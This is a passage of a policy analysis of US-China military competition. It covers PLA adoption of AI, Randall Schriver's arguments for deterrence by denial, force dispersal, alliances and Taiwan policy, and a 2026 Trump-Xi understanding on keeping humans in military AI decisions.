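The CSET study and the Commission's findings mostly concern what the PLA wants, and there is much less public evidence about what it uses. Stokes told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2024 that China was researching military AI extensively, but that public information about the PLA fielding it at scale was "fairly sparse". He said Chinese drones still relied heavily on human operators. He thought the PLA probably already used AI for some cyber and intelligence tasks, and would next adopt it for logistics, maintenance and training, where it could adapt commercial products.

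That testimony is a poor guide to what Chinese software can do now, because AI has become far more capable since then. Many of the obstacles Stokes described are less likely to have changed, because they stem from how the PLA is organized and run. They include a lack of trained personnel, rivalry between bureaucracies, corruption and the Communist Party's need for tight control.

Data is another obstacle. A system trained on civilian photographs needs military examples before it can reliably tell a destroyer from a decoy, and the PLA has no recent war from which to draw them. Beauchamp-Mustafaga said that PLA writers understand how important data is, but that outsiders can hardly judge how good the PLA's data is or how well the PLA manages it.

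Stokes pointed out that the Pentagon can assess a system when it is built, but that a system that keeps learning may behave differently later. The PLA would have the same problem, and the false proficiency reports that Jones and colleagues describe would make it worse, because officers who exaggerate their units' performance may also exaggerate their software's performance.

Commanders also have to trust the system. Suppose it recommends a missile strike on a ship that turns out to be a Japanese ferry. The officer who approved the strike, with a political commissar at his side, would answer for both the military and political consequences. Stokes thought this could make mid-level officers reluctant to use AI, since it sometimes fails in unexpected ways.

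But distrust could also speed up adoption. Xi has publicly criticized his officers' ability to command, and Stokes said that leaders with too much faith in AI might try to make every decision at the top and use AI to pass them down. Beauchamp-Mustafaga worried that someone would offer Xi "a magical AI system" and that he would decide it could not be worse than his officers. Both witnesses said it was too early to tell which way the PLA would go. Unlimited access to Nvidia chips would not solve any of these problems.

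The PLA may also be able to use models that Chinese companies have already trained, which takes much less compute than training its own. The chairmen of two House committees published an investigation of Chinese models two days after the Commission's report came out, and announced it in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). In the report on that investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, have "near-frontier performance", but that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

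The report's five main findings deal mostly with the spread of these models through the American economy. A public annex titled "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force" covers PLA use. Zhipu is a Chinese AI developer, and the Cyberspace Force is responsible for cyber operations. Such a link could be more revealing than a request for chips, because it connects a particular developer with a particular part of the PLA. But it could be anything from a research contract to software that military hackers use every day. The public annex is less than a page long, and the committees put further material in a classified annex.

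## What does he conclude for US deterrence and military advantage?

AI plays only a small part in Schriver's advice on how to deter China. Since 2018, he has argued that China is building forces for a few particular conflicts, above all one over Taiwan, and that the United States should make Chinese leaders expect to fail in each of them. He wants better weapons, forces that can survive missile strikes, and closer alliances. His argument has changed little as he has moved from the Pentagon to a think tank and then to the Commission. His March 2021 testimony is the best evidence that he believes it himself, because he held no government post at the time.

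### Winning the "known contingencies"

At the May 2019 briefing, a reporter asked whether China planned to defeat the US military conventionally or thought it would need nuclear weapons. Schriver said China wanted to supplant the United States as the leading power in the Indo-Pacific. He thought it was focused on prevailing in "known contingencies" in the East China Sea, Taiwan and the South China Sea, and along its land borders. He said these would probably involve the United States because of its commitments in the region.

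If he is right, comparing the two countries' total military strength is misleading, because China could have the weaker military overall and still win a short war over Taiwan. The island is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese mainland, while reinforcements from California have to cross the Pacific.

Later that year, Schriver (2019), in *Testimony on ARIA Implementation and the Indo-Pacific Strategy*, told a Senate subcommittee that "having the capability to win wars is the best way to deter them." Strategists call this deterrence by denial, in which the attacker holds back because it expects to fail. Under deterrence by punishment, the attacker might succeed but would face consequences afterward, such as sanctions. Denial is more demanding because enough American and allied forces must be nearby and able to keep fighting after the first Chinese strikes.

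Schriver was speaking for the Pentagon in 2019, but he set the same standard as a private citizen. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in March 2021, he said the United States should be highly confident that it would prevail in a range of known contingencies (*Americas Way Forward in the Indo-Pacific*, hearing transcript, 2022).

### Keeping the United States out

At a hearing he co-chaired on 21 March 2024, Schriver gave his fullest account of how China might try to stop American forces from intervening in a conflict. According to the transcript, the U.S.-China Commission's *Hearing on China's Evolving Counter Intervention Capabilities* (2024), he preferred the term "counter-intervention" to American analysts' usual "anti-access/area denial" because it describes China's purpose, to "keep us out".

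Schriver thought American forces made this easier by staying where they had been based since the Second World War and the Korean War. Between a quarter and a third of the US forces deployed in the Western Pacific were in Okinawa, within reach of Chinese missiles.

Thomas Shugart of the Center for a New American Security told the hearing that, according to Chinese military writings, whether the United States intervened would depend largely on what it expected to risk and lose. Chinese missiles could therefore keep the United States out without being fired, if a president expected to lose too many ships and aircraft. In 2017, Shugart and a colleague estimated that a surprise missile attack could crater every runway at the major US air bases in Japan and destroy more than 200 aircraft on the ground. He said the threat had since become far more serious.

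Schriver supports spreading forces out. If 60 fighters shared one base, a missile strike that closed the runway would ground them all. If they were spread evenly over six airstrips, the same strike would ground only ten, but each airstrip would need its own fuel, weapons, air defenses and repair crews. He cited new sites in the Philippines, airstrips in the Pacific islands and more training in Japan's southwestern islands as progress.

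He also saw two problems with this plan. The United States was making these moves openly, so the PLA could adapt while they were still at an early stage, and in his written statement he asked whether some of them were "agreements on paper only". The new sites would also put more allied territory at risk, which could make allies less willing to host American forces.

### New technology or more munitions?

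In May 2019, a reporter asked Schriver when China would have as many advanced warships, submarines and bombers as the United States. He said it would not be hard for China to pull ahead in total numbers in some categories. But he thought investment in new domains, such as space and cyber, would make the balance depend on more than "how many platforms one side has or another". He wanted the United States to keep its technological edge. In 2021 he said this depended mostly on "out-innovating the other side" and called on the government to support entrepreneurs.

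Senator Chris Coons challenged this part of Schriver's argument in October 2019. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *ARIA (Asia Reassurance Initiative Act) in Action* (2020), Coons pointed out that a missile costing about $10 million could destroy an aircraft carrier that costs billions. Schriver said that recent budgets were moving toward cyber, space, hypersonics and AI. Coons replied that most of the money still went to large, expensive systems. Schriver then said that American forces had to disperse and that older platforms had their advocates, but he saw a need to keep investing in some of them for other missions. He did not name anything the Pentagon should give up, which left Coons's main question unanswered.

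Shugart's testimony suggests that industrial capacity may matter more than new technology. He said China's shipyards routinely build more tonnage in a year than American yards did at the peak of their emergency program in the Second World War. He wanted the United States and its allies to prepare visibly for a long war by stockpiling supplies and designing weapons that factories can make quickly. A force that has 300 long-range missiles and fires 30 a day will run out after ten days, however advanced the missiles are.

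Schriver had recognized the problem years earlier, when he told senators in *Testimony on American Leadership in the Asia-Pacific* (Schriver, 2018) that the Pentagon's budget addressed shortfalls in the advanced, long-range munitions needed for a major war in the region. He and Shugart therefore differ mainly in emphasis. But when Schriver gave the House his own recommendations in 2021, he talked about innovation and new ground-based missiles and did not mention stockpiles. This omission is significant because his standard of prevailing in a war requires enough missiles to finish it.

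### Allies and a clearer position on Taiwan

Schriver has consistently described alliances as an American advantage that China cannot match. In 2021 he singled out those with Japan, South Korea and Australia. He also thought India could help by deterring China on their shared border and operating more effectively in the Indian Ocean, though he did not expect a formal alliance.

At the same hearing, Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that there were limits to what some partners would do and that the United States should not ask them to choose sides. This is a serious problem for Schriver's plan, which depends on access to allied territory. If Japan refused to let American aircraft fly combat missions from Okinawa, for example, a large part of the force he wants to protect could be of little use.

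On Taiwan, Schriver went further in 2021 than he had in office. In May 2019, when a reporter asked whether the US military would defend the island, he described what American law required and said the president would consult Congress. Two years later, he told the House subcommittee that the United States should replace "strategic ambiguity", the policy of not saying whether it would fight, with "strategic clarity and tactical ambiguity". The US government would say openly that it had an interest in Taiwan's survival outside Beijing's control. It would not say how it would respond to a particular attack, and he pointed out that a blockade is different from an all-out assault.

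This leaves some ambiguity, because a country can declare an interest without promising to fight for it. Steve Chabot, the subcommittee's senior Republican, wanted an explicit commitment to be "there with Taiwan" if China attacked. Haass also supported strategic clarity, but said the United States must have the forces to back up its commitments.

### Raising the cost of coercion

Schriver recommends a different approach to gray-zone activity, meaning actions short of war such as harassing ships or arming disputed islands. He calls this approach "cost imposition," which means penalizing China for coercion. At the 2019 briefing, he gave the example of the Pentagon withdrawing China's invitation to RIMPAC, a large multinational naval exercise, because of China's behavior in the South China Sea. He said the penalty could be in an unrelated area as long as China understood the connection.

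When a reporter asked whether the policy was working, Schriver conceded that China had "changed some facts on the ground" by building up its outposts, but said it had not managed to enforce its claim to the sea. This is a weak test, since the policy would count as a success as long as other countries' ships could still pass. Missing a naval exercise is also a small penalty for building a string of armed islands. By November 2025, Schriver was warning that Chinese maneuvers in the same waters had come "alarmingly close" to killing a Philippine mariner.

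In the same statement for the Commission, he said that Chinese incursions into Taiwan's air defense identification zone had risen from 20 in 2019 to 3,075 in 2024, an increase of 15,000 percent. A government asks aircraft approaching through such a zone to identify themselves. The zone extends well beyond the government's own airspace, so these flights did not necessarily enter Taiwan's airspace.

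His arithmetic is right, but the 2019 figure is a poor baseline. Taiwan's defense ministry began publishing daily counts only in September 2020, so earlier totals probably come from scattered announcements and miss some flights. If the real number for 2019 was 100, the increase would be about 3,000 percent.

The rise is still steep when measured from a later baseline. At the 2024 hearing, Reva Price, then the Commission's vice chair, said the Commission had noted at least 1,390 incursions in its 2023 report. The 2024 total is more than twice that, although the earlier count may not cover a full year. The 2024 flights average about eight aircraft a day, enough to tire Taiwan's pilots and make preparations for a real attack harder to notice. But they are much better evidence of growing pressure than of a decision to invade.

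### Readiness and opportunistic aggression

Schriver has pointed to weaknesses in the PLA's training and command, and some critics of urgent American rearmament argue that the PLA is less ready for war than its equipment suggests. But Schriver does not think the United States can rely on those weaknesses. In 2021, Chabot asked him about Admiral Davidson's prediction that China could invade Taiwan within six years. Schriver doubted that anyone could be so precise, because the date would depend partly on what Taiwan and the United States did in the meantime.

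This is a reasonable answer, since new American weapons and bases take years to prepare and the PLA may improve during that time. But it also makes his argument hard to test, because if China does not attack, he can say that deterrence worked and a skeptic can say that the PLA was never ready. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment provides some evidence for deterrence. FAPA's *U.S. Reaffirms Taiwan's Arms Delivery Priority, Six Assurances* (2026) interprets it as saying that possible American intervention significantly complicates Beijing's calculations, though FAPA lobbies for Taiwan and has an interest in that interpretation.

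In November 2025, Schriver added the danger of "opportunistic aggression," in which China would move against Taiwan while a conflict in Europe or the Middle East tied down American forces. This danger depends less on the PLA's own progress. He said China's cooperation with Russia, Iran and North Korea increased the risk. The four countries would not need a joint plan, because Chinese leaders could see that American carriers and air defenses were elsewhere.

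The war with Iran in 2026 shows how this could happen. Yugmarg's *US commander highlights the threat China poses* reported that the United States had used huge numbers of missiles and guided weapons against Iran, and that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, had avoided the question of how many missiles he had left. Those weapons could take years to replace, so the danger could continue after the fighting ends.

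China has not attacked Taiwan, which suggests that an American distraction alone is not enough to prompt an attack. A war in the Middle East does not help the PLA land an army or keep it supplied.

### Would his policy feed an arms race?

American efforts to deter China may also encourage it to build more weapons. At the 2024 hearing, Price said that China began its buildup partly because of its experience in 1996, when the United States used credible military threats to stop it from escalating a crisis over Taiwan. At the 2021 hearing, Nadège Rolland of the National Bureau of Asian Research said that Beijing had interpreted the Obama administration's "rebalance" to Asia as containment and devised a strategy to counter it.

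Schriver acknowledges that the two sides react to each other. In 2024 he spoke of a Chinese "action-reaction cycle", but his concern was whether the United States was moving fast enough to stay ahead of it. He came closest to answering the objection in his 2019 Senate testimony, when he said the United States was competing because Chinese leaders had decided they were in competition with it and were developing capabilities to erode its advantages.

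The history of missile deployments partly supports his view. Until 2019, the US-Russian missile treaty barred the United States from having the kinds of land-based missiles that China was building, and China did not hold back in response. Now that the treaty is gone, Schriver wants the United States to consider deploying such missiles in the region, and China may well respond by adding more of its own.

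He does not think competition has to end in war. At the May 2019 briefing, he said the Pentagon did not call China an enemy and expected the two countries could "compete and not spiral into a conflict". In October he told senators that contacts between the two militaries were meant to reduce risk. Both statements were official policy, and they express an expectation more than they explain how a crisis would be contained. By November 2025, he was warning that miscalculation over China's gray-zone activity could lead to a larger conflict.

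### The Commission's recommendations and a Chinese reply

Schriver said in November 2025 that one of the Commission's key recommendations addressed opportunistic aggression. Other recommendations in that year's report were intended to maintain deterrence in the Indo-Pacific, preserve American primacy in space and strengthen ties with allies. The Commission also proposed a single agency to manage sanctions and export controls. In its 2026 report, it marked 10 of its 30 recommendations as key, according to Radio Free Asia, which highlighted AI, chips and data security as the main subjects. The report also has chapters on Taiwan and on India's place in US strategy. These are all the Commission's recommendations, and it is unclear from them which ones Schriver thinks matter most.

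The day after the 2025 report came out, the Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times published *USCC's Arrogant Report Lacks Ability to Understand China and the World* (2025), which accused the Commission of treating China's normal development as a security threat. The article quoted Li Haidong, a professor at the China Foreign Affairs University, who called the report a "highly politicized document based on pre-set conclusions". It also argued that many of China's supply-chain measures were responses to American restrictions.

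Li's criticism is somewhat persuasive, given the Commission's mandate. But the article is mostly about trade and technology. It does not dispute the Commission's claims about Chinese ships, missiles or flights near Taiwan, so it does little to weaken Schriver's case for deterrence.

### The Trump-Xi understanding on military AI

The United States and China took a small step toward limiting military AI in November 2026. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This appears to be much broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

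The agreement's scope is unclear. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others only of major military actions. A rule covering any decision could forbid a ship's guns from firing automatically at an incoming missile, while a rule covering only major actions would not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

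Schriver does not appear to have commented on a rule requiring a person to approve attacks. Such a rule fits his 2019 view that the United States and China can reduce risks while they compete, but it would do little about the military balance that worries him. The PLA could still use AI to find American ships, rank targets and guide missiles, as long as a person approved the attack. Compliance would also be hard to verify, as Stokes warned him in 2024. Even so, both governments have a reason to follow the rule without inspections, since neither wants its software to start a war.
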